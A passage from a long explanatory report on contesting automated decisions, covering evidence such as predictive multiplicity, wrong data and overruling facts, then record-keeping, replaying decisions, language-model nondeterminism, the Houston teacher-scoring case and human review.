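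An office could instead sort appeals by the fault they allege. If 200 people dispute the same coded rule, staff can check it once and correct every affected case, including those of people who never appealed. For public comments, officials can count distinct arguments rather than letters, which removes most of the advantage of sending thousands of copies. Preventing wrong refusals would reduce the load further, and Karusala and colleagues argue that the decision process itself should do more of that work. For example, a phone call to Martin about her payslips would have taken less time than any appeal.

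Making appeals harder would also reduce their number, mainly by deterring people who already struggle to appeal. Few of the people MiDAS accused appealed, which was a sign that the notices had failed. Landau and colleagues say that agencies should carry out the paper's other recommendations, including simpler appeals, without waiting for research on the flood of appeals.

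## The evidence that can show a decision is wrong

A reviewer needs a reason to change a decision, even when a chatbot has turned a weak case into a fluent letter. Many researchers have expected explanations of the model to provide that reason. Lyons and colleagues suggested that explainability enables contestability, although the submissions they analysed gave little detail about what an explanation should contain. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König argue that standard explanations are too weak to overturn a decision. They propose three stronger kinds of evidence: disagreement among equally good models, errors in the person's data, and relevant facts the model did not use.

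### What it means for a decision to be wrong

Suppose the bank in the opening example lends only to people whose probability of repaying is above 0.80, and its model gives the applicant 0.73. Freiesleben and colleagues separate three things:

1. The true state is whether she would repay the loan. If the bank knew this, it would lend to everyone who would repay and to nobody else, but it can't know it in advance.
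2. The decision her features warrant depends on how many people with the same features (income, debts and so on) repay. If her features are x, this probability is p(x), and the bank should lend if p(x) is above its threshold τ, here 0.80.
3. The actual decision depends on the model's estimate of p(x), which it calculates from the data in her file. Both the estimate and the data may be wrong.

Any threshold produces some mistakes. If 100 applicants each really have a 0.73 probability of repaying, the bank refuses them all, even though about 73 would have repaid. By setting τ, the bank chooses how often it will accept refusing people who would repay and how often it will accept lending to people who would not.

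A refusal can fit an applicant's features and still be wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively contestable if it is wrong about the applicant's true state, and epistemically contestable if it differs from what the applicant's features warrant. They add two weaker levels of contestability for errors about similar applicants.

| Level | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
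| Normative | The decision does not match the true state | The bank refuses her, but she would have repaid |
| Epistemic | The decision does not match what her features warrant | Her real probability is 0.85, but the model estimates 0.73 |
| Somewhere contestable | The model decides wrongly about her or someone similar | It approves a similar applicant whose real probability is 0.74 |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate for her or someone similar is off | It gives a similar applicant 0.95 instead of 0.85, and rightly approves him |

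An error at either of the two lower levels is not enough to reverse a decision, because almost every model makes a mistake somewhere.

Under this account, the applicant can challenge the decision only by the bank's own standards. She can argue that the bank has misjudged her, but not that 0.80 is too strict or that the bank should ignore her postcode. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such ethical objections aside. They also assume that the bank wants to find its mistakes, though they acknowledge that in many real disputes the two sides want different things.

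### Why explanations rarely settle a case

Three common methods explain a decision by changing the model's inputs and observing the results:

- A counterfactual explanation names a change, usually the smallest one the software can find, that would have reversed the decision.
- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) runs many slightly altered copies of an application through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. A positive weight on income means that more income raised the score for similar applications.
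- Anchors looks for a short rule that almost guarantees the same decision for similar applications, such as "refuse if the loan runs for more than 31 months and the applicant's checking account is low".

An applicant can compare these explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German loan records and found that it refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight. These results are suspicious because borrowing more should not make someone a better risk. But the researchers had deliberately let the model overfit, meaning that it learned quirks of its training data. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would also have exposed the problem.

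Even a justified suspicion doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. If a model refuses one applicant and approves another so similar that they deserve the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval.

Freiesleben and colleagues construct an example with a single feature, x, between 0 and 1. The true probability of repaying equals x, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. The model is faulty: it estimates 2x when x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant with x = 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, so the bank refuses her. She learns from a counterfactual explanation that the bank would have approved her at x = 0.26, where the estimate is 0.52. She can rightly object that such a small difference should not matter. But the true probabilities, 0.20 and 0.26, are both below the threshold, so her refusal is correct and the model's mistake is the approval at 0.26.

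If an Anchors rule conflicts with sound common sense, the conflict can likewise reveal a wrong decision about a similar applicant. A conflict between common sense and a LIME explanation is even weaker evidence, because the model's probabilities may be off even when all its decisions about similar applicants are right. Common sense can also be wrong. A bank may have a good legal reason to lend to an 18-year-old but refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, and a very high income may come from unstable self-employment.

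These results are about reversing a decision, but Huang and Grote require only enough evidence of a possible error to start a review. An odd explanation might provide that evidence. The applicant at 0.20 would then get a review and lose. This is acceptable if reviews take little staff time, but such conflicts would do little to help an office with few reviewers decide which cases to examine first.

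### Discrimination and the choice of counterfactuals

Huang and Grote distinguish decisions that are wrong because they discriminate, because they rely on patterns that do not hold for the person, or because the data or formulas contain errors. Counterfactuals are most useful for identifying discrimination, where they can expose reliance on a factor that the operator is not allowed to use.

The main example is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. A lawsuit alleged that hiring software used personality tests that were irrelevant to low-skill service jobs and led to the rejection of people with certain mental health conditions. The relevant counterfactual was whether Behm would have got an interview with a better test score. If so, he still had to show that his condition had lowered his score and was not relevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs that could help him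 show this, but another applicant with the same score might not have such evidence.

Many counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal. Behm might also have got an interview if he had had more work experience, but knowing this would not have helped his complaint. Huang and Grote argue that a person should be able to rely on any counterfactual that exposes a forbidden factor, even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision.

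The number of tests needed to check for every forbidden factor grows quickly with the number of characteristics. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if either her race or her sex were changed, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing one characteristic at a time would miss this. With three characteristics, each with one alternative, there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

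### When equally good models disagree

Developers make many choices that the data do not settle, such as the type of model, its settings and the random numbers that start its training. These choices lead to predictive multiplicity, in which models that perform equally well overall disagree about the same person. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that makes mistakes could in principle have made them about different people. Some disagreement is therefore normal and does not mean the developer was careless.

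Suppose the bank builds 20 equally good models by the same process, and 13 refuse the applicant while 7 approve her. If her features warrant approval, the 13 are wrong. If they warrant refusal, the 7 are wrong. Nobody needs to know which is the case to see that at least 7 of the 20 models, or 35%, are wrong about her. In general, the lower bound is the smaller of the two shares:

min(13/20, 7/20) = 0.35

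The 35% figure describes how often the bank's way of building models gives the wrong answer on her file, not the chance that her refusal is wrong. The bank used one of these models, and it refused her. That decision is wrong if her features warrant approval and correct if they warrant refusal, even though seven models would have approved her. We can't infer from the split between the models how likely each of these is, and the bank could even argue that the majority supports its decision.

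The split makes it harder for the bank to treat its model's decision as final. If its model differs from one that approves her only by a random number, the bank has no good reason to prefer its own. It should look for more information, and the reason for the disagreement helps show how much is missing. Estimates ranging from 0.78 to 0.82 across the 20 models would mean that she is close to the threshold and a minor fact could decide the case, while a range of 0.45 to 0.95 would mean that the models can predict very little about people like her.

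Twenty models also give only a rough estimate. If the bank built many more, the share that approve her could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the estimated bound is too low on average, and that this error disappears as the number of models grows.

Agreement between models does not prove that a decision is right. If all 20 models refuse an applicant, the bound is zero, but they all learned from the same data. If that data included too few self-employed people, all 20 could wrongly refuse a self-employed applicant.

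Frohnapfel and colleagues propose an "individual conflict ratio" to measure how much models disagree about each person. A developer can calculate it for any type of model by retraining the model with different settings, starting points or variations of the data. They want developers to give the results to operators, who can then decide whether the output for a particular person is reliable enough to use. Freiesleben and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, would also tell the person about the disagreement. This matters in a dispute, because a bank that knows its models disagree may prefer not to mention it.

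### Searching for a convenient model

The 7 approvals out of 20 count as evidence only if nobody chose the models to get a particular result. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested how often someone who wanted a different decision could find a model that gave it. They trained more than 2,000 models on each of four standard datasets. They kept those whose error was within 1% of a reference model's, which represented the choice of an analyst with no stake in the outcome. Then they counted the people for whom at least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision.

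| Dataset | Decisions a search could reverse | With further checks on the models |
|---|---|---|
| US home-equity credit applicants | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Florida defendants | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| US census records, predicting income | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German loan applicants | 48.5% | 35.0% |

The further checks compared how well the models ranked people, whether their probabilities matched actual rates, and how they treated protected groups. These checks reduced the problem but did not remove it. The German figures are the least certain because they cover only 200 people.

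Editing a trained model's internal numbers by hand was even more effective. Chou and colleagues could reverse every decision in the validation data except one, with hardly any change in overall performance.

In a dispute, a bank could use these methods to search for a model that refuses a troublesome applicant, and her expert could use them to search for one that approves her. One equally good model that approves her therefore proves very little. Freiesleben and colleagues want the models to be drawn at random and without regard to the applicant's data, so that the share of models approving her is meaningful evidence.

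An auditor who can only send test cases to a model would miss that someone had manipulated it, whether by editing it or by picking it from hundreds of candidates. With the code and training data, the auditor could discover the editing but not the picking, because the code does produce the chosen model. For a single analysis, such as expert evidence in court, Chou and colleagues recommend that the analyst commit to a search plan beforehand. For models in continuous use, they recommend keeping dated versions so that any dispute is about the version that made the decision.

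They also tested Reconcile, an algorithm that corrects two disagreeing models by comparing their predictions with actual outcomes. On the German data, the deliberately chosen model's decision still prevailed for about 42% of applicants, compared with 20% for a model chosen at random. Part of this gap is because a random model often already agrees with the reference model.

### Wrong data and what-if access

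A decision is easiest to challenge when it relies on wrong data, provided the applicant can find the error. The explanation may never mention the wrong figure, as in Aisha's mortgage case.

Freiesleben and colleagues want people to see the data used in their case and to have what-if access, which lets them run the model on a limited number of other inputs. Suppose the loan applicant finds a stranger's debt of $4,000 in her file. If she runs the model without the debt and its estimate rises from 0.73 to 0.84, the bank should lend to her under its own rule. If the estimate rises only to 0.76, the error didn't change the decision. In either case, she has to prove that the debt isn't hers, because she can enter any figure into the model.

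The argument assumes that the model gives the right result for the corrected data. The bank can hardly dispute that assumption while it uses the same model to decide everyone else's application.

Huang and Grote similarly propose letting the person choose a limited number of questions to ask. Under their proposal, Behm could have tested whether a better personality score or a different race would have got him an interview. The company could not have told him only that a PhD would have helped.

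But people may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows his own life but not which part of it is causing the pain. They suggest that a case worker could help people choose their questions, as a doctor would. The operator could also publish which features influence the model most on average. An applicant who suspects a particular error should test that first. Someone with no idea what went wrong may learn more by trying different kinds of change.

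What-if access works only for facts the model takes as input. If the hospital's fatigue model has no field for thalassemia, Yaojun cannot show by changing his answers that his diagnosis matters.

### Facts the model did not consider

Overruling evidence is a relevant fact that the system never considered and that would reverse its decision. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a professor accuses a student of cheating, and she can produce early drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history. The accusation may have been reasonable given what the professor knew, but he should reconsider it once he has seen the new evidence.

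They base this on the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed in 1947. Under this principle, people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available to them. A decision maker who uses more evidence correctly should do at least as well on average as one who lacks it, because they can ignore evidence that doesn't help.

Freiesleben and colleagues try to prove a version of this for automated decisions. In Theorem 6, they claim that if the bank knows the true probabilities, using more features never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But they assume in the proof that applying the threshold τ always produces the fewest mistakes. This is true when τ is 0.5, because the bank then chooses the more likely outcome for each person, but it need not be true at other thresholds.

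Suppose τ is 0.9, and 1,000 applicants look identical, each with a 0.91 probability of repaying. The bank approves them all, and 90 fail to repay, an error rate of 9%. A new feature then divides them into two equal groups with probabilities of 1.00 and 0.82. The bank approves the first 500, who all repay. It refuses the other 500, although 410 of them would have repaid, so the error rate rises to 41%.

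The bank is still better off. A threshold of 0.9 makes sense if lending to someone who defaults is nine times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the average loss per applicant is:

- before: 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081
- after: 0.41 × 0.1 = 0.041

The additional evidence halved the bank's weighted loss but caused 410 wrong refusals. The theorem therefore needs either a threshold of 0.5 or a measure of loss that reflects the costs used to set the threshold. With the second correction, the principle still gives the bank a reason to consider new evidence, but applicants as a group may not benefit.

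The original claim does hold for appeals against refusals at any threshold of 0.5 or more. The bank reverses a refusal only if the new evidence raises the applicant's probability above τ, and so above 0.5. If it rises to 0.95, a refusal would be wrong 95% of the time and an approval 5% of the time. The damage in the example came from using the new feature on people the bank would otherwise have approved. An office that invites refused applicants to submit more evidence avoids this, provided it doesn't start demanding the same evidence from everyone.

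In practice, nobody knows the exact probabilities. The bank has no model of how much an unusual fact should count, so the applicant has to explain why it matters, and the two sides may end up negotiating. Freiesleben and colleagues think the bank should be most willing to listen when its model performs poorly or is very uncertain about her. Some mistakes can't be shown by any evidence available at the time of the decision. For example, an applicant who looks certain to default may later win the lottery and repay the loan.

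### Gaming, privacy, copying and cost

Operators have reasons to resist disclosing all this information. Huang and Grote acknowledge that people who understand a model may change their details just to get a favourable result. Better-off people can do this more easily, which could increase inequality. The danger is greater with recourse, which concerns the next application, than with a challenge to a past decision. To overturn a past decision, the applicant has to prove a fact about her situation, and a favourable answer to a what-if question is not enough to do that.

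Repeated queries can also reveal sensitive information or allow someone to reconstruct the model. Privacy protections work only if queries are limited, but a person with fewer queries is less likely to find the error. Huang and Grote would balance privacy against the chance of finding errors according to what is at stake. A limit per person may not prevent someone from copying the model. If a bank refuses 10,000 people and allows each of them ten queries, a competitor who collected the answers could have up to 100,000. The bank could reduce this risk by having a case worker run the queries, or by restricting them to facts the applicant disputes.

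Another objection is the cost of training several models, employing case workers and answering every new piece of evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest a decision may be meaningless without this support, and that an operator who can't provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. Huang and Grote say that the alternatives, such as having independent experts certify models, leave the affected person with nothing she can do herself. But they don't say what cost would be too high.

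Showing people their own data costs little. Training 20 models on ordinary loan data should be manageable, since Chou and colleagues trained more than 2,000 on each dataset for one paper. Considering unusual evidence is the only one of the three that helps someone like Yaojun, but it is probably the most expensive because it takes staff time for every case.

### Scoring a system's contestability

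A bank might prefer a single score that shows how contestable its system is. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, offer one. Their Contestability Assessment Score runs from 0 to 1 and combines eight properties:

| Property | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 |
| Who may challenge a decision | 0.12 |
| Traceability through logs | 0.12 |
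| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 |
| Adaptation in response to challenges | 0.10 |
| Auditing | 0.10 |
| Ease of challenging a decision | 0.07 |
| Quality of explanations, as users rate it | 0.07 |

This idea of contestability is much broader than that of Freiesleben and colleagues, who consider only evidence for reversing an individual decision. It also covers practical matters, such as whether people can challenge a decision for free, with a clear timeline and in their own language.

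However, adding the properties together can hide the lack of one that contestability depends on. Moreira and colleagues score an example hospital system that looks for disease in chest X-rays. Clinicians can challenge its results, but patients have no formal appeal and nobody tells them they have a right to object. The system still scores 0.551. A system that let nobody challenge anything could score as much as 0.81, because it would lose only the 0.12 for who may challenge and the 0.07 for ease.

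Moreira and colleagues' formal definition of contestability includes the success rate of the group that does worst when challenging decisions. That rate would expose the patients' problem, but their score leaves it out. They also admit that the scoring relies on subjective judgements. The questionnaire is useful as a checklist, but an office would learn more from a test with planted errors.

### Decisions built from arguments

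Another approach is to build the decision out of arguments that people can dispute one by one. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) say in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that a contestable system must be able to explain itself, interact with the person contesting a decision, and correct its reasoning if the objection succeeds. The person must give grounds for the objection. They recommend computational argumentation, which represents reasons for and against a conclusion in a form that software can evaluate.

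Leofante and colleagues give the example of a lender that requires continuous employment and counts any career break as an interruption. Suppose it refuses a loan to a woman who took parental leave. LIME could show her that career breaks counted against her. If she can see the steps of the reasoning, she can object to the rule that treats parental leave as a gap in employment. The lender could then add an exception, which would also help other parents. Leofante and colleagues distinguish her objection from one that disputes only the outcome and from one that challenges the whole model.

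Recent proposals combine this approach with language models. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design in which a language model suggests arguments and a separate program works out which of them stand. If a user adds an objection or changes the strength of an argument, the program recalculates the result. This would let people add overruling evidence. For example, a patient could add a diagnosis that the original arguments had ignored.

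*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) tests such a correction on treatment recommendations. The system favoured a radiotherapy dose of 60 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) because four supporting arguments outweighed two objections. The objections were right that 40 gray is usually more suitable for elderly patients. The researchers adjusted the strength of some arguments and clarified two descriptions related to surgery, which improved the recommendations. Because they changed the general framework, the correction could also affect other patients, and a hospital would need to test it on those patients' cases before adopting it.

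The reliability of the formal calculation depends on the quality of the arguments put into it. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the calculation's guarantees depend on the language model extracting the arguments accurately and completely. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) adds that users may submit misleading evidence, by accident or on purpose. It suggests controlling who may contribute and giving more weight to trusted sources, though this could disadvantage people whom the institution already distrusts.

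Somebody also has to decide how strong each argument is. Freiesleben and colleagues criticise an earlier system, Algocate, because it needs a complete logical statement of the operator's rules and a ranking of its arguments by strength. A lender that has never decided how much parental leave should matter can't supply that ranking, so the applicant will need someone at the lender with the authority to decide how much it matters.

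## Records that let a decision be reproduced

Much of the evidence in a dispute is useful only if the operator can show what its system did when it made the decision. Suppose the refused loan applicant complains in September about a decision from March. By then the bank has removed the stranger's debt from her file and replaced its model. If it kept neither the old file nor the old model, it can tell her what it would decide now, but nobody can establish whether the debt caused the refusal. This favours the bank, because she has to prove the error.

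Landau and colleagues say that a contestable system must be able to reproduce a decision when someone challenges it, giving the same outputs for the same inputs.

### What to keep

For the loan applicant, the bank would need roughly these records (the details are invented):

| Record | Example | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | Debts of $14,000, including $4,000 reported by a credit bureau | Were the facts right, and who supplied them? |
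| Software and model version | Model 4.2 and the code that prepares its data | Did a later update change the result? |
| Parameters | The numbers the model learned in training | Can anyone run the same model again? |
| Thresholds and rules | Lend only above 0.80 | Did the bank follow its own rule? |
| Output | 0.73, refuse | Does the refusal letter match the result? |
| What the officer saw and did | A screen with the score but no list of debts; refused after two minutes | Did a person really consider the case? |
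| Later changes | Debt removed in June, model 5.0 from July | Why does the file look different now? |

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, gives similar advice in the *Automated Decision-making Better Practice Guide* (2025). The audit trail should identify who created, changed and viewed each record, who made the final decision and under what legal authority, and users should not be able to alter the trail. The system may also need to run earlier versions of its rules, because agencies sometimes make backdated decisions. A letter to the person affected can leave out a complicated calculation if the audit trail contains it and they can ask for it. Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, has suggested a duty to record the information put into automated systems and where it came from.

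Software can log most of this automatically, but the officer has to write down her own reasons. She should do so when she decides because, as Brandes (2026) points out in *Record Sufficiency*, a reader can't tell an accurate record written later from a rationalisation. Brandes also made 164 faulty versions of three invented records and ran the standard automatic check of a record's format on them. It caught those that lacked a required field but none of the others, and it accepted a record that left the rule and the route for a challenge blank. No such check can detect a false record, and Brandes cites a survey in which some practitioners described colleagues falsifying records or adjusting their timing.

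Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, want organisations to document every stage, from commissioning a system to investigating it, but warn against recording indiscriminately because too much information can hide what matters. They also argue that a reviewer who doesn't understand the model can still assess a good deal, such as which factors its designers chose and what data it received about the person.

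### Replaying the loan decision

With these records, an analyst at the bank could replay the March decision and then correct it:

1. She loads the March data, model 4.2 and its data-preparation code into a separate copy of the system, and runs the application unchanged. The result should be 0.73. If it is 0.76, the record is missing something, and she has to find out what before she can trust any comparison.
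2. She removes the stranger's debt from the original file and lets the software recalculate everything that depends on it, such as the ratio of debt to income and the number of open accounts. If she changed only the total debt, the error would survive in the other figures.
3. She runs the application again with everything else unchanged. As in the earlier what-if example, the result is 0.84, which is above the threshold.

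The old model matters as much as the old data. Suppose the analyst also tries the current model:

| | File as it was in March | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Model 4.2 (March) | 0.73, refuse | 0.84, lend |
| Model 5.0 (current) | 0.70, refuse | 0.78, refuse |

If the bank had kept only model 5.0, it would have tested the corrected file, got 0.78, and told her that the debt made no difference, even though the debt had determined the March decision.

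Lyons and colleagues ask whether an operator can make a new decision without an input it used in error. Removing an input is harder than correcting a figure. If the bank should never have considered the applicant's postcode, the analyst has no correct value to enter, and the model may treat a blank as a sign of risk. The bank could train a new model without postcodes, but running that model would not replay the March decision.

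### Checking a decision against written rules

A replay shows what the system did, but the reviewer still needs a standard to judge it by. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes writing that standard in advance, as a formal specification of what each component must and must not do. It treats a challenge as a request to check whether the system followed this specification in the contested case.

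Their example is Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The German competition authority cleared the airline, but made clear that it didn't matter that an algorithm had set the prices. An airline that wanted to be ready for such a complaint would take these steps:

1. Its lawyers and developers list the laws and policies that apply to the system.
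2. They turn each one into a constraint that someone can check.
3. They write the constraints in a formal language that a computer can test against records of events.
4. They discuss the result with staff and, where possible, with customers and regulators.

Airlines sell similar seats in price tiers, starting with the cheapest. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest two constraints. The airline must sell out the cheaper tiers before it opens more expensive ones, and a tier's price must stay within 30% of its average for the same route and day over the previous five years. If that average is €100, the price can be anywhere from €70 to €130. To check both constraints, the airline needs records of each tier's prices and of when it went on sale and sold out, but it doesn't need to know why the algorithm chose a particular price.

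The method can therefore test inputs, outputs and the order of events without examining the model's internals. Michigan, for instance, could have required a named person to review every fraud finding, and a check of the logs would have shown each finding that MiDAS made without that review. But such a check can't show whether 0.73 was a good estimate of the applicant's chance of repaying. Checking a rule against using race could confirm only that race was not among the inputs, and the model might still infer it from her postcode.

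The check also depends on how accurately the specification translates the law. Aler Tubella and colleagues would like regulators to approve the specification, so that complying with it would be enough to dismiss a complaint. That would be risky with a standard like medical necessity, because a specification can easily omit the factor that matters for one patient. They acknowledge that complex rules are hard to formalise, and expect the method to work best where the rules are clear and concern the system's own behaviour.

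If records are missing, they suggest running the decision again under observation, which can still reveal some violations. They had not built the system, and called for trials in real organisations. Landau and colleagues later cited the paper in their recommendation on reproducibility for its advice on version control and record-keeping, which was already good practice in software engineering, rather than for its more original idea, the formal specification.

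### The Houston teachers' scores

The Houston school district could not reproduce the scores it used against its teachers. The software company SAS produced them with its Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS). The system compared the test-score growth of a teacher's pupils with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A teacher whose result was below −2 got the lowest of five ratings. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

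According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), SAS kept its source code, equations, decision rules and assumptions secret from the teachers and the district. The district did not audit the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' expert also could not reproduce them, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

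An acknowledged mistake was also hard to correct. Each score depended on the results of other teachers' pupils, so the district would have had to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might have changed every other teacher's score. Tiny errors could change a rating, since a teacher at −2.01 was rated lower than one at −1.99.

The court relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a case about two air traffic controllers dismissed over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so they could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. The Houston judge agreed that teachers were likewise entitled to test their scores, but he did not think this required SAS to give up its trade secrets. He wrote that if a public agency bases such serious decisions on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy.

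This was less of a victory than Lyons and colleagues suggest. The district had asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. He refused on the claim about fair procedure but ruled for the district on the others, including one that the scores had no rational connection to effective teaching. The parties settled in October 2017, so no court finally decided whether the district had violated the constitution.

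Under the settlement, the district may not dismiss a teacher over a value-added score that the teacher cannot independently test or challenge. The union's *Federal Suit Settlement* (AFT) reports that the district also paid $237,000 in legal costs. Education Week (2017) reported that the district itself could not see how SAS calculated the scores. A contractual right to the logs and code would have let the district check the calculations, regardless of whether the scores measured good teaching.

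### Decisions made with language models

An office that uses a language model may be unable to reproduce a decision even with perfect records. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally picking at random among the likely tokens. If the operator sets the "temperature" to zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should produce identical answers.

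In practice, language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

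The main cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. Computers round as they add, so a different order can slightly change the result. One applicant's answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment, which the bank has no way to record.

Running a model again on identical inputs can change who is shortlisted for a job. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had models score 572 CVs for jobs in 11 occupations, seven times each, with identical inputs and ordinary random sampling. They averaged the scores to find the top five candidates for each job. In a typical run, GPT-6.1 Sol left 18% of those candidates off the shortlist, and GPT-6 Luna left off 30%. Ties for fifth place explain some of these omissions.

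*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a small test in which five decision models, which choose among fixed answers and don't write text, answered 50 questions twice. Four made the same choice both times on every question, and the fifth did so on 96% of them, though the probabilities behind the choices often differed slightly.

Results vary most in borderline cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical variation hardly affects tokens the model is nearly certain about, but significantly affects those with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) repeated JEV's judgements five times on one set of answers, and its verdict changed only where its average probability was within 0.1 of an even split. An applicant just below the threshold may have the best reason to appeal, and their result is also the most likely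 to change by chance.

A single rerun with a corrected input is weak evidence when a model's decisions vary between runs. Suppose a model refuses an applicant in 16 of 20 runs on her original file, but in only 5 of 20 after someone removes a debt listed in error. The correction clearly matters, but a single approval on the corrected file might have been luck, since the model also approved her in one in five runs with the debt included. The analyst should also keep the wording of the file unchanged. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) reports that when researchers rewrote complaints in another style, the decision about money differed between versions in roughly 3 to 6% of comparisons.

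Engineers can now remove the variation caused by batches. Thinking Machines Lab ran the calculations in a fixed order, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a set of requests took 42 seconds with this method instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for a widely available serving system. Two newer designs, *LLM-42* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026), reduce the slowdown by making only the requests that need it reproducible. An office can't predict which decisions people will challenge, so it would have to make every decision about a person reproducible, but it could leave out work such as summarising meetings. A replay may still fail on different hardware or software.

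Offices that rent a model from a supplier have fewer options for reproducing a decision. *BlockLock* (November 2026) says that current serving systems do not provide reproducibility in practice. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that results will not be fully deterministic even at temperature zero. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI gives a similar warning and provides a code that helps users notice when its system has changed. An office can use the code to see that a replay may not be valid, but cannot use it to restore the old system.

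The supplier may also update or retire the model. Rao and Callison-Burch requested the "latest" version of JEV and did not record which version produced the results of their main runs. They had a good idea which it was, because they had logged the version in a separate test the same day. A benefits office that made the same mistake might discover it only at an appeal two years later. The office should request a specific version by name and log the version the supplier returns. If it runs an open model on its own computers, it can keep a copy, which is the surest protection against retirement.

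A model's explanation of its decision is also generated text, and may not describe what produced the decision. If the office asks for an explanation months later, it gets a new text, possibly from a different model. A better test is to change the fact cited as the reason and run the case again. If the stated reason for a refusal was a short work history, a longer one should make approval much more common across repeated runs.

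Under Landau and colleagues' standard, a decision is not contestable if it comes from a hosted model that can't repeat its answers. That seems right for high-stakes decisions, but the exact request sent to the model and its exact answer are still worth keeping. These records can show that the model received a wrong fact, though not whether that fact changed the result.

### Reproducible mistakes

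Reproducing a decision does not show that the method behind it was sound. Repeating Robodebt's calculation would always have given the same wrong figure, because it would have divided the same annual income by 26. The Houston judge called a score "accurate" if SAS had calculated it correctly by its own method, and he treated whether that method measured good teaching as a separate question.

Newer systems can also give consistent results that are wrong. Laya, another decision model in the hiring study, gave identical results in all seven runs but was hardly better than chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 30 questions about legal documents. JEV gave the same answer every time on 24 of them, but three of those answers were wrong. A replay can reveal that a decision depended on a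 wrong debt or an old model, but it can't detect a fault present in both the original run and the replay.

### How long to keep the records

Good records can conflict with privacy. An expert checking one Houston teacher's score would have needed test results for children across Texas whom that teacher had never taught. Aler Tubella and colleagues accept that exhaustive record-keeping may interfere with data protection, and the Ombudsman asks agencies in its guide to collect only the minimum personal information they need.

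Deleting records early reduces the harm from leaks and misuse, but it hurts people who discover an error late. An office that finds a miscoded rule after three years needs the old inputs to work out whom it wrongly refused. One compromise is to treat personal data differently from rules, thresholds and software versions. The latter usually contain little personal information, so the office can keep them for as long as anyone might dispute a decision made with them. It can limit the personal data to what the system used, restrict who may see it, and delete it once the time for challenges has passed, unless a statute sets another period.

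If the office deletes the data sooner, it should bear the consequences. In *Banks*, the controllers could not prove that the laboratory had made a mistake, but they won because they had no chance to test the samples themselves.

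## Review by a person who can change the decision

Good records can show that a stranger's debt caused a refusal, but the refusal stands until someone with the authority to change it reverses it. In a hypothetical case, a health insurer's software refuses to pay for a spinal injection that a woman's doctor ordered for her back pain, and she asks for a review.

### From filing to outcome

If the insurer had been paying for regular injections and now wanted to stop, it could keep paying until the review ended, as *Goldberg* required of welfare offices, so any delay would be at its own expense. This is her first request, however, and suspending the refusal would still leave her without an injection. She needs a fast answer, and an even faster one if waiting could seriously harm her.

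The reviewer should be someone who had no part in the refusal and gains nothing by upholding it. When a school in England turns a child away, the parents can appeal for free to an independent panel, as *School Choice with Appeals* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega, 2026) describes. If the parents win, the school admits an extra child, so the panel can correct a mistake without taking a place from another family.

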